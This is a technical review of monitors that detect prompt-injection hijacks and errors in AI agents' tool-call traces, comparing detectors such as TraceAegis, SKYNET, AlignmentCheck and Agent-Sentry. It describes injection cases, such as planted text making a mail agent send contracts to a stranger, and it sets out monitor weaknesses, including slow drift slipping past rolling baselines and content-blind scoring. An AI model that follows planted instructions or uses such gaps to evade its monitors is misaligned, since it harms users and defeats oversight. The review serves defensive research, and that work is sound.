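Normal behaviour also changes over time. An agent's owner may add a tool, rewrite its instructions or switch to a new model, and steps that used to be rare become routine. A baseline frozen at deployment then produces more and more false alarms. Bista and colleagues give an upper bound on this increase. If the old and new distributions of scores for harmless sessions differ by a total variation distance d (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event), the false-positive rate can rise from at most ε to at most ε + d. With a target rate of 1% and a distance of 0.04, up to 5% of harmless sessions could trigger alerts.

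A rolling baseline uses only recent sessions. AWS recommends it because a frozen baseline will eventually flag every day as anomalous. Its guidance suggests a weekly window for agents that developers are still changing and a month or longer for stable ones, but cites no measurements to support these periods. A short window also provides less data for the baseline, since an agent with five sessions a day completes only 35 in a week.

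Rolling baselines can also hide slow changes. If an agent's data retrieval grows by 2% a week, each week looks much like the last, but after half a year the agent retrieves 67% more than at the start. An attacker could exploit this by changing the agent's behaviour gradually. AWS wants monitoring to catch slow trends, such as an agent handing more and more cases to people, but a weekly window would detect these poorly. One remedy is to also keep a fixed copy of the baseline and compare current behaviour with it from time to time.

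A rolling baseline adapts too slowly to handle sudden changes. On the day after a model update, it still consists almost entirely of the old model's sessions. AWS recommends matching anomalies with changes to the model and configuration, so that an analyst can see whether the alerts began with a release. The model that produces the anomaly scores may also change, and Bista and colleagues advise collecting fresh harmless examples and recalculating the threshold after any update to it.

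Resetting the threshold alone may not be enough. Abbasi and colleagues tested this with tools absent from the detectors' training data, using 200 unlabelled traces to restore the earlier alert rate. One detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless traces, and another caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

### Are agents more predictable than people?

All baselines built from past behaviour depend on that behaviour being fairly regular, and practitioners disagree about whether agents' behaviour is. According to the summary of their talk, Rittinghouse and Huang got substantially fewer false positives by profiling each agent within its organisation than by profiling users alone. They attributed this to agents' logic being more constrained than human behaviour. They also said that no two of their agents behave identically, because each customer builds its own. These claims are compatible, since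 agents can differ widely from one another while each stays consistent.

TechRadar's article, by contrast, argues that agents are less predictable than people. People work regular hours and use the same applications, whereas an agent may run at 3 am, contact dozens of services within seconds and choose its own way to complete a task. Its baseline can also change at any point. But people may be less predictable than this suggests. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that each user's normal behaviour also shifts over time, and that telling unusual work from malicious work requires knowing the person's role and current task.

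*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured part of the variation by running six models ten times on each of 19 tasks and comparing the 1,140 traces. To score how similar the order of tools was in two runs, it counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, "search, read, send" and "search, search, read, send" differ by one insertion, so they score 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The average over all tasks was 0.87. For the tools' arguments, the share of values that two runs had in common at each step averaged only 0.69. Vague requests reduced the two averages to 0.79 and 0.52.

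Tool order varies less than tool arguments within a trace. Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in arguments and task failure, which suggests that most of this variation is harmless. A detector that flags every unusual argument will raise many false alarms, but one that ignores arguments will miss harmful ones, such as a stranger's address.

The experiment repeated identical requests with simulated tools and did not include people, so it cannot settle the dispute. The answer probably depends largely on how varied an agent's tasks are. An agent that only processes invoices may well behave more regularly than the staff it works with, while a general assistant's behaviour changes with every request. Shavit's sessions resembled a general assistant's work, mixing email, calendar and file tasks, and the history baselines caught at most 11.4% of hijacked calls in them.

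## How do detectors score the order and structure of an agent's steps?

In Yagubyan's repeated runs, agents varied the order of their tool calls less than the arguments, so order is a natural feature for a detector to learn from past sessions. Forrest and colleagues recorded only whether one system call had ever followed another. A transition model also records how often one step follows another, so a detector can treat a rare transition as more suspicious than a common one.

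### A transition model for the mail agent

The simplest version is a first-order model, which predicts each step from only the one before it. In this invented example, a mail agent has three tools and has completed 96 harmless sessions. For each pair of steps, software counts how often the second directly followed the first, then turns the counts into probabilities. The probabilities in each row of the table add up to 1.

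| Previous step | Next: search | Next: read | Next: send | Next: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Search | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Read | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Send | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

None of the 96 sessions began with sending a message, yet the table gives that step a probability of 0.01. This comes from Laplace smoothing, a correction also used in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits such models to agent traces to estimate reliability rather than to find attacks. The estimate is

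p = (c + 1) / (n + k)

where c is how often the transition occurred, n is how often the agent moved on from the previous step, and k is the number of possible next steps. For a session that starts with sending, p = (0 + 1) / (96 + 4), or 0.01. Without the correction, p would be 0, and one new transition would make the whole trace impossible.

Smoothing makes unusual steps harder to detect when data are scarce. If the agent has used a tool only four times, a step that has never followed it still gets a probability of 1/8, so no step after that tool can look very unusual.

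The surprisal of a step with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A step with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a step with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits. The surprisal of a whole trace is the sum of the surprisals of its steps.

| Trace | Transition probabilities, including the end | Total surprisal | Average per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, read, send | 0.91, 0.80, 0.35, 0.77 | 2.3 bits | 0.6 bits |
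| Send, read, send | 0.01, 0.03, 0.35, 0.77 | 13.6 bits | 3.4 bits |
| Search, read, search, send, send | 0.91, 0.80, 0.40, 0.09, 0.11, 0.77 | 8.8 bits | 1.5 bits |

The first trace is an ordinary summary. In the second, the agent sends a message before looking at anything, and the first two transitions account for 11.7 of the 13.6 bits.

Long traces accumulate surprisal even when every step is normal, so a detector might compare the average surprisal per transition instead of the total. But averages can hide a single odd step. In a session with 50 transitions, a transition that adds 6.6 bits to the total raises the average by only about 0.13 bits.

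The third trace is the hijacked session from the start of this report. It looks slightly unusual, but it could score the same if the user had really asked for a summary and for the contracts to be sent to the new accountant.

### What the order of tools leaves out

Suppose the planted text tells the agent to send the summary to a stranger instead of the user. The trace is still search, read, send, so its surprisal is 2.3 bits, the same as for the honest session, and no threshold can separate the two.

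*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much worse a detector performs when it ignores content. The main test used RAS-Eval, a benchmark in which an attacker alters a tool's inputs, outputs or both. A detector trained on labelled sessions had an AUROC of 0.64 when it used only tool names, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of each response. The AUROC rose to 0.92 with embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's meaning) of the arguments and responses.

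Even the version with embeddings often missed bad arguments. In one run, it caught 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed inputs alone. Zavrak suggests that replacing one file path or document number may change the embedding too little to stand out from normal variation.

Order contributed little in this experiment. A graph network that modelled the links between calls reached the AUROC of 0.92, while a set of decision trees that pooled the embeddings and discarded the order reached 0.975. RAS-Eval favours detectors that ignore order, because its attacks mostly change the text rather than the sequence of tools. The attacked sessions also came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so differences in writing style may have helped the detectors.

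A first-order model also uses only the previous step to predict the next one. In the mail agent's table, sending after a search has a probability of 0.09 whether or not the agent read a stranger's message just before the search. A second-order model uses the last two steps, but it needs much more data. The number of probabilities to estimate rises from 12 to 39 with three tools, and from 420 to 8,420 with 20 tools.

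*Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses between the two with the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a closer fit and penalises extra parameters. The first-order model passed a goodness-of-fit test on all seven collections of controlled traces. It has not yet been tested on raw traces from the main agent benchmarks, so it is unclear whether predicting each step from only the one before it is enough for working agents.

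A detector can also attach conditions to the transitions it allows. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, describe Praetor as an automaton with guards on the parameters. TraceAegis also combines order with conditions, and it has a method for tasks whose steps can come in several orders.

### TraceAegis: splitting traces into units

*TraceAegis* learns rules from harmless traces in a gateway's log. It needs only the tools' names, inputs, outputs and order, so it works without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

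One of its two test agents is a clinic assistant that takes a patient's symptoms and returns checklists for the right departments. It first fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, then requests department recommendations, then calls a separate checklist tool for each recommended department. The clinic has 18 departments, and the earlier patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs checklists for two of them, which the agent can request in either order.

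The method starts by giving each tool a level, based on the earliest position at which it appears in any harmless trace.

| Tool | Position in first trace | Position in second trace | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom keywords | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Department recommendations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Orthopaedics checklist | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Psychiatry checklist | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Orthopaedics and psychiatry end up on the same level, so the method treats them as independent. If the agent had only called oncology after orthopaedics, oncology would sit on level 4, as though it depended on orthopaedics. A later trace with oncology in third place would move it to level 3. After a move like this, the method checks every other trace that contains oncology, adjusts the levels of the tools after it, and repeats the process until no level changes.

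It then cuts each trace into execution units, each containing one tool from each level. The first trace becomes two units: (keywords, recommendations, orthopaedics) and (keywords, recommendations, psychiatry). This reduces what the detector has to learn, because 18 units cover all 306 ordered forms that visits to two departments can take.

Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It merges rules that have the same tools, so a second case with arm pain would give "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

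The detector checks a new trace in two stages. The structural check splits the trace into units and flags any unit that never appeared in the harmless traces. If the agent calls orthopaedics before fetching the symptom keywords, the trace fails here. A trace that passes goes on to the semantic check, where a language model compares each unit's details with the rule for that unit. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat, the trace would fail this check, even though the agent called the tools in a familiar order.

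The semantic check treats two sets of conditions as matching if at least one item in the first is similar in meaning to an item in the second, and it does not penalize a trace for extra items. This avoids false alarms over wording, but it could let a wrong argument pass if a right one accompanies it.

### How well TraceAegis worked

The second test agent handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. The developers collected 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces had unfamiliar sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. The developers summarised performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

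F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The paper's introduction gives an F1 of 0.93 for the clinic and 0.96 for purchasing. The closest detailed results, from the language model DeepSeek-V3, reverse the two figures, with 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. Prompting DeepSeek-V3 to judge the traces without the learned rules gave an F1 of 0.850 for the clinic and 0.842 for purchasing.

TraceAegis's structural check did not depend much on the choice of language model. For the purchasing agent, it caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five models tested. The semantic check varied more between models. Of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, it caught 130 with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model.

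Removing the levels cut the F1 score with DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic data from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the conditions cut it to 0.908. Without levels, the language model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one muddled rule and left the oncology step out of part of it.

The reported rates imply about 10 false alarms in 300 harmless test traces (3%) for the clinic agent and 21 in 300 (7%) for the purchasing agent. Both agents follow set workflows, which may keep these rates low. A general assistant would probably produce unfamiliar units much more often, and the structural check would flag them all.

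The developers also tried TraceAegis on a working system at a technology company. The system's agent collects context, prepares it, retrieves and analyses code, runs a verification, and then writes a report on possible vulnerabilities. In a sandbox, the company's red team, which attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses, planted material that disrupted this process. In one case, the agent wrote its report before running the verification.

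TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences, or 94.3%. The paper calls this figure accuracy, but it is recall. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the trial, so we can't tell how many alerts the company would have received during normal work.

### Trajectory Guard: rebuilding a trace from a summary

TraceAegis flags every unit it has not seen before. A neural network can learn more general patterns, so it can avoid flagging a new but sensible sequence.

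*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) first tested a simple method that averages the embeddings of a trace's steps and passes the result to standard anomaly detectors. The best detector had an F1 of only 0.69. Averaging discards the order of the steps and dilutes the odd ones, so one wrong step in a ten-step trace contributes only a tenth of the average.

Trajectory Guard processes the steps in order with a recurrent autoencoder. The encoder updates a running summary after each step, and the decoder tries to rebuild the whole sequence of embeddings from the final summary, which is 128 numbers long. The summary is too small to store every possible sequence, so the network learns patterns that are common in its training traces. It should rebuild familiar sequences well and strange ones badly, so a large rebuilding error is a sign of an anomaly.

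The detector is trained both to rebuild the trace and to match it to the user's task. If a user asked about a phone bill and the agent followed a sensible sequence for booking a flight, the rebuilding error could not reveal the mistake.

A second network therefore turns the task into 128 numbers as well, and training brings each task closer to its own trace than to traces from other tasks. For each comparison, the penalty is

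max(0, d₁ − d₂ + 1)

where d₁ is the distance from the task to its own trace and d₂ is the distance to another trace. If d₁ is 0.4 and d₂ is 2.0, there is no penalty. If d₂ is only 0.9, the penalty is 0.5, and training pushes the other trace away. The total training loss adds half the rebuilding error to this penalty. On validation data, matching alone gave an F1 of 0.82 and rebuilding alone gave 0.75, while both together gave 0.92.

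Advani trained the network on 5,752 valid traces. For the main test, GPT-5 made abnormal traces by inserting one to three wrong steps into valid ones. In one example, the agent looks up new music releases and a rock chart, and GPT-5 added steps that close the music app and open a podcast app. Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.94 on traces made of structured tool calls and 0.88 on traces written as plain-language commands. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 5% of valid traces.

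Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per trace on a GPU and 161 on a CPU. Three LLM judges, which are language models used to classify traces as suspicious or not, took between 557 and 735 milliseconds over the internet. At 32 milliseconds, an organisation could run the check before each consequential tool call without a noticeable delay. One judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was slightly more accurate on the combined data, with an F1 of 0.95 against 0.92 for Trajectory Guard.

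The accuracy figures are less certain. GPT-5 also generated the abnormal traces that Advani used to set the threshold, so the detector may be tuned to the kinds of mistakes GPT-5 generates. Results on two outside benchmarks only partly address this concern. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of the 3,802 attacked traces in RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failures in another collection, but neither test included harmless traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

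The detector also does worse on long traces. Its F1 was 0.96 for traces of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with 11 or more. Advani attributes this to the summary's fixed size of 128 numbers, whatever the trace's length. Long valid traces are therefore harder to rebuild, and the detector is more likely to wrongly flag them as anomalies.

### SKYNET: comparing whole workflows

SKYNET, Zhang and colleagues' detector, represents a workflow as a graph. Each node is a plan, a tool call, a message between agents or a system event such as a timeout, and it records the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and the status. The edges show which steps came earlier and how messages moved. They also show which agent delegated work to which and how data reached an agent, which a sequence of steps does not show.

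The group assumes that harmless workflows keep four properties, or invariants. For training, software copies each harmless workflow several times and makes the smallest possible change to each copy that breaks a single invariant.

| Invariant | What holds in harmless workflows | How an altered copy breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Agents do work that fits their roles | Gives one action to an agent with the wrong role |
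| Provenance and trust | Data come from expected sources, and untrusted data do not drive important actions | Takes one input from a different source |
| Dependency and coordination | Agents hand over work in a coherent order | Removes or adds one handover |
| Stability | Retries and loops stay within bounds | Makes a loop run too long |

Other copies keep all four invariants. The software may reword an unimportant note, swap two independent steps, or cut a workflow short so that it resembles one still in progress. Training teaches the model to place each workflow close to its valid copy and far from the broken ones. This requires no examples of real attacks or failures, although the group's knowledge of both informed its choice of invariants.

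Two separate neural networks process each graph. The semantic encoder processes the labels on steps and links, such as roles and tools. The structural encoder processes the shape of the graph, including how many links each step has and how far it is from the start and end. With separate encoders, a workflow should stand out even if only its steps or only their arrangement is unusual.

Both encoders use the same kind of training loss. With a single broken copy for comparison, it is

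L = −ln [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) ]

where s₁ is the workflow's similarity to its valid copy, s₂ is its similarity to the broken copy, and τ controls how strongly differences count. Suppose τ is 0.5 and s₁ is 0.9. (The values are invented.) If s₂ is 0.1, the loss is 0.18, but if s₂ is 0.8, the loss is 0.60. Training therefore concentrates on broken copies that still look almost normal. In practice, the sum also includes valid copies of other workflows, which keeps the encoders from placing everything in the same spot.

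After training, each workflow is a point whose coordinates combine the outputs of the two encoders. Software groups the 4,494 harmless training workflows into 150 clusters, an average of 30 in each. The group calls the cluster centres benign modes, and each represents one normal way of working. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest mode:

S = min ‖z − c‖²

where z is the new workflow's point and c runs through the 150 modes.

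Using several modes avoids the problem with averages when an agent has more than one normal pattern. Suppose half of the harmless workflows lie near (0, 0) and half near (10, 0). A new workflow at (9, 1) is close to the second group and scores 2. With a single mode at the overall average, (5, 0), it would score 17.

SKYNET is also fast enough to run during a task. It took an average of 81 milliseconds to score a finished workflow. When it rescored a workflow after each new step, each check took an average of 5 milliseconds at step 1 and 105 at step 20, though the slowest 5% of checks at step 20 took more than half a second.

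### SKYNET's results

The group compared SKYNET with six other detectors, all trained on the same harmless workflows. The table includes three of them: the group's rerun of TraceAegis; GUARDIAN, which models collaboration between agents as a graph that changes over time; and F-GAE, a general-purpose graph autoencoder developed for industrial equipment.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall on Agent-SafetyBench (111 attacks) | Recall on AgentErrorBench (200 failures) | Recall on ATBench (497 mixed cases) |
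|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | 0.89% | 100% | 100% | 82.7% |
| F-GAE | 2.14% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 84.3% |
| TraceAegis | 3.38% | 96.4% | 94.5% | 34.6% |
| GUARDIAN | 0.18% | 100% | 100% | 18.3% |

These detectors score about the same on the first two benchmarks. On ATBench, SKYNET is far ahead of TraceAegis and GUARDIAN, but F-GAE has slightly higher recall even though it uses no information about how agents work. SKYNET's advantage over F-GAE is its lower false-positive rate, which works out to about 5 false alarms in 562 harmless workflows instead of 12.

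TraceAegis's recall fell from 96.4% on Agent-SafetyBench to 34.6% on ATBench, so a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a high score on another. The rerun may not be a fair test of the original method, since Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own graphs instead of gateway logs. The original flags any unit it has never seen, so a benchmark full of unfamiliar tools should raise its recall, but the adapted version presumably grouped tools into broader categories.

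The researchers removed SKYNET's parts one at a time to find out which matter. They did this in a separate run on the pooled benchmarks, where the full detector caught 94.8% of anomalies, compared with 89.4% in the main test.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 94.8% | 0.71% |
| No structural encoder | 90.6% | 0.89% |
| No copies that break an invariant | 90.7% | 1.07% |
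| No workflow-specific method of altering copies | 93.5% | 0.98% |
| One mode instead of 150 | 65.6% | 0.71% |

Using many modes clearly helps, because recall falls by almost a third with a single mode. The evidence for the other parts is weaker. Removing any one of them lowered recall by at most 4.2 percentage points, less than the 5.4-point difference in the full detector's recall between the two runs. The false-positive rates differ by only one or two workflows out of 562.

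SKYNET was weakest on indirect prompt injections, which are among the most important cases. In ATBench, it caught 57 of 77 (74%), compared with 37 of the 39 injections that came directly from the user's side and all 25 attacks that used malicious tools. Its semantic encoder uses an action's type and tool but not the text of its arguments, so a message to a stranger can look the same as one to a colleague. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors like theirs need separate checks on content.

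### Does SKYNET recognise attacks or unfamiliar data?

The group claims high recall with a false-positive rate below 1%, but the test only loosely supports that rate. It produced 5 false alarms in 562 harmless workflows, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.1% for the true rate. At 1,000 harmless workflows a day, that would mean about 3 to 21 false alarms.

A larger test would narrow the interval, but the harmless workflows and the anomalies would still come from different collections. All the harmless workflows come from ETO, in which agents do household tasks, science exercises and online shopping in simulated environments, so a detector could do well just by recognizing whether a workflow came from ETO. AgentErrorBench overlaps most with ETO because it also includes household and shopping tasks, but a different group released it, and its records may differ in other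 ways.

ATBench could have provided a better test because it has 503 safe traces, which Zhang and colleagues did not use, as well as 497 unsafe ones. Zavrak trained several detectors on both kinds, and the standard classifiers had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. The best of these classifiers flagged 21% of the safe traces and caught only 61% of the unsafe ones. These detectors work differently from SKYNET, so their results don't show how SKYNET would have done, but they suggest that safe and unsafe traces are much harder to tell apart when both come from ATBench.

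Zavrak also pooled ATBench and RAS-Eval with 832 harmless sessions from a third source, which contributed no attacks. The best AUROC rose to 0.986, but Zavrak warns that the detectors may have partly learned to recognise which source a session came from. Running SKYNET on ATBench's safe traces, with its threshold unchanged, would help show whether it responds to attacks or to unfamiliar data. If it flagged most of the safe traces, its high recall on the unsafe ones would mainly reflect unfamiliar data.

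## How do language-model judges and layered detectors work?

An LLM judge can compare the text of a call's arguments, which SKYNET ignores, with the user's request. Judges are slow and expensive, so some systems use a cheaper detector to choose what the judge reads.

### AlignmentCheck: judging actions without tool results

As Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues explain in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), AlignmentCheck runs after each of an agent's actions. It gives a language model three inputs:

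- the user's original request
- the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, cut to a fixed length
- the latest action, with the agent's reasoning, the tool name and the arguments

The judge has to give the agent the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether that action pursues a goal the user did not set. An action fails only if it is clearly unrelated to the request and has an apparent effect. Indirectly related actions pass, as do actions with no apparent effect, such as waiting.

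In the hijacked mail session, the user asked for a summary, so sending contracts to an outside address should fail the judge's check. The search for contracts might fail too, because one worked example in the judge's instructions treats reading a user's private notes as misaligned when the user only wanted a news summary.

The judge does not receive tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. In one recorded test, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent's first call fetched one of those sites, and the judge passed it in 0.9 seconds. The second call fetched a site the user had not mentioned, and the judge flagged it in 1.5 seconds without receiving the contents of the first page.

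Leaving out tool results makes it harder for planted text to manipulate the judge, although the agent may still repeat that text in its reasoning or tool-call arguments. But the judge then cannot check an action against material the user told the agent to use. If the office worker asks the mail agent to send the contracts to the address in the accountant's latest message, the judge receives the address but not the message, so it cannot check whether the address belongs to the accountant or a stranger. And if the user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email, legitimate jobs may look unrelated to the request.

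Meta tested AlignmentCheck on 600 scenarios of its own, half of which contained attacks. AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of the attacks and flagged 2.5% of the harmless scenarios when it used Llama 4 Maverick, a large model with public weights, as the judge. Small judges raised more false alarms, and their explanations could be wrong even when their verdicts were right. In one hijacked shopping session, the smallest model correctly flagged the action but gave a failed product search as the reason.

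The group also replayed AgentDojo runs from ten models. Attacks had succeeded in 17.6% of the attacked runs, and AlignmentCheck would have cut that to 2.9%. But it raised more false alarms than in Meta's own scenarios. Of the 970 harmless runs, 463 had completed their task, and the published rates imply that AlignmentCheck flagged 45 of those 463, or 9.7%.

Checking every action gives each session many chances of a false alarm. If each check independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a session with ten actions would have a 9.6% chance of at least one.

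Google has a similar judge that can block a tool call before it runs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that the judge compares each proposed call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. In Google's example, hidden text in a planning document tells a finance agent to delete drafts, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user did not ask for it. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and advises customers to review them in a trial mode before enforcing them.

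### TrajAD: finding the step that went wrong

AlignmentCheck judges one action at a time. TrajAD (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the agent's own errors, not attacks. It reads the trace so far, including tool results, and identifies the first faulty step. The agent could then return to the state before that step and try again instead of restarting the whole task.

Training it required thousands of faulty traces with each fault's position marked. The group made them from correct traces in AgentBank, a public collection covering mathematics, programming, web navigation and other tasks. For each correct trace, software picked a step, usually near the middle, and introduced one of three kinds of error.

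| Kind of error | Change to the correct trace |
|---|---|
| Task failure | Replace the reasoning with a flawed version, or use a wrong tool or invalid arguments |
| Inefficiency | Insert a loop or detour that does not affect the outcome |
| Unwarranted continuation | Make the task impossible, or signal that it is finished, and have the agent carry on |

A language model then wrote the rest of the trace as though the agent had continued from the error. Because the software had chosen the altered step, it could label the error's position automatically. The process produced 31,742 faulty traces, each paired with its original. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with 94.5% of the labeled positions.

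The group then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a trace and write a short report with a verdict and the faulty step. The training loss is

L = −Σ ln P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where X is the trace with its instructions and yₜ is the t-th token of the correct report. If the model gives the correct step number a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11. Training therefore rewards the model for naming the right step as well as for noticing that something is wrong.

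To count as locating an error, a model had to give the exact step and describe the error in words at least loosely similar to the reference. The group added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
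| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 68.6% | 64.7% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini, untrained | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3.3% |

Here "untrained" means not trained on this task. Liu and colleagues conclude that general models fail to locate errors regardless of size, but the largest one they tested had only 8 billion parameters, so a much larger judge might do better. TrajAD had also learned how the reference descriptions were worded, which may have widened its lead.

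The altered traces may also contain an unintended clue. A language model wrote everything after the error, while the correct traces come from AgentBank, so TrajAD could do well partly by detecting where the writing style changes. Testing it on errors that agents made themselves while working would avoid this problem.

TrajAD's ability to locate errors partly carries over to unfamiliar tasks. A version trained without any tasks in simulated physical environments located 38.3% of the errors in those tasks, compared with 11.5% for the untrained model and 52.5% for a version trained on them too.

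Returning to an earlier step also works only if the agent can undo what it has done since, which is possible for an edit to a draft but not for a sent email.

### Agent-Sentry: three layers of checks

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, put two cheaper checks in front of a judge. Their system records the source of every argument in a tool call, which could be the user's request, a trusted source such as a contact list, or an untrusted one such as an email. Before the agent sends or changes anything, the call goes through up to three layers:

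1. A classifier estimates the probability of an attack from 17 features, such as which tools came before and how many arguments have untrusted sources. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher. It passes the rest on.
2. An allowlist contains argument values from earlier harmless runs, such as known recipients. The call can run if its values are familiar and come from trusted sources. Otherwise it goes to the judge.
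3. An LLM judge allows or blocks the call.

Unlike AlignmentCheck's judge, this one receives short excerpts of the untrusted text that supplied the arguments. It can therefore check whether an account number appears in the bill the user mentioned, but it is also exposed to text that an attacker may have written. It looks for values that come from an instruction rather than from ordinary content. The researchers acknowledge that this check would not reliably stop a convincing fake invoice containing the attacker's account number.

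In one Agent-Sentry example, a user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and planted text tells it to email a colleague called Lily. Lily is a legitimate contact, so an allowlist of addresses alone would let the message through. Agent-Sentry records that her address came from a tool result rather than from the user. The classifier and the allowlist both leave the call undecided, and the judge blocks it because the user did not ask to email anyone.

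The main test used 5,380 recorded traces from seven agents, including 2,081 with successful injections. The researchers also tried the judge alone and a version with hand-written tests instead of the trained classifier.

| Version | Attacks blocked | False-positive rate | Decisions reaching the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, trained classifier | 96.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Three layers, hand-written tests | 95.3% | 10.7% | 31.0% |
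| Judge alone | 95.4% | 2.0% | 100% |

The judge alone was about as accurate as the full system with the trained classifier, so the main benefit of layering here is speed. Judging every consequential call would take 2.4 seconds per trace, compared with an average of 0.07 seconds for the layered version. Layering also makes the system less dependent on the judge's prompt. With an untuned prompt, the judge alone blocked only 75.5% of attacks and stopped 18% of harmless traces.

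These results may not hold for other kinds of requests. The trained system still blocked 90.9% of attacks in the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a related benchmark, but its false-positive rate rose to 35.6%. Many of these tasks leave important details for the agent to find, such as the account number in a bill. A legitimate number then comes from an untrusted source, just as an attacker's would.

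The paper's abstract gives better figures for these benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. For these figures, the researchers combined hand-written tests into rules and evaluated the rules on the same traces they had used to build them. On traces held back from that process, the rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

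In April 2026, Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection, which combines statistical models with an LLM judge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. The service reviews logged sessions instead of holding calls while it checks them, and by September it was available in a private preview.

Google Cloud describes three layers of detection. Statistical and lightweight machine-learning models first scan the logs for outliers. A language model then examines the flagged sessions and explains its verdicts. The third layer analyzes individual tool calls and the history of their arguments. Each finding has a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly.

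*Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an inventory agent. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call causes an error or explicitly breaks a policy. A judge that checked each call separately might pass them all, because each one fits the request. But the number of similar calls across the session is unusual, and the language model then has to judge whether someone is copying the catalogue or browsing it.

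Google Cloud's overview gives no recall or false-positive rates, so a customer cannot tell how many attacks the statistical models miss before the language model runs.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a cheap detector scores every session, a judge reads only the sessions it flags, and the system raises an alert only if the judge flags them too. The probability that both flag an attack is the probability that the detector flags it, multiplied by the probability that the judge flags it *given that the detector did*. The same applies to harmless sessions:

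R = r₁ × r₂

F = f₁ × f₂

The system has recall R and false-positive rate F. The detector alone has recall r₁ and false-positive rate f₁. The judge's recall r₂ and false-positive rate f₂ apply only to sessions the detector has flagged.

The table works through an example with 100,000 sessions. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| | Attacked | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 99,900 |
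| Flagged by the detector | 90 (90%) | 4,995 (5%) |
| Also flagged by the judge | 81 (90% of 90) | 200 (4% of 4,995) |

The system's recall is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, and its false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2%. The judge reads only 5,085 sessions and removes 96% of the detector's false alarms. But it never receives the ten attacks that the detector missed, so even a perfect judge could not raise recall above 90%.

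Lowering the detector's threshold would let fewer attacks through. If the detector flagged 98% of attacks and 20% of harmless sessions, the judge could catch up to 98 attacks, but it would have to read 20,078 sessions, almost four times as many.

The judge's rates in these formulas should come from a test on the sessions that the detector flags, not on all sessions. The detector sends the judge the harmless sessions that look most like attacks, and the judge may be more likely to misclassify those too. In its AgentDojo replay, Meta ran AlignmentCheck alongside PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that scans the text an agent reads for phrases typical of attacks. PromptGuard flagged seven of the 463 completed harmless runs. AlignmentCheck flagged 9.7% of all 463, but the published rates imply that it flagged three of those seven. The sample is small, but it suggests that the two monitors tend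 to raise false alarms on the same runs.

LlamaFirewall raises an alert if either monitor flags a run. The table compares this with a system in which AlignmentCheck reads only what PromptGuard has flagged. The last row follows from the published rates, assuming each monitor's verdicts stay the same when the two are combined.

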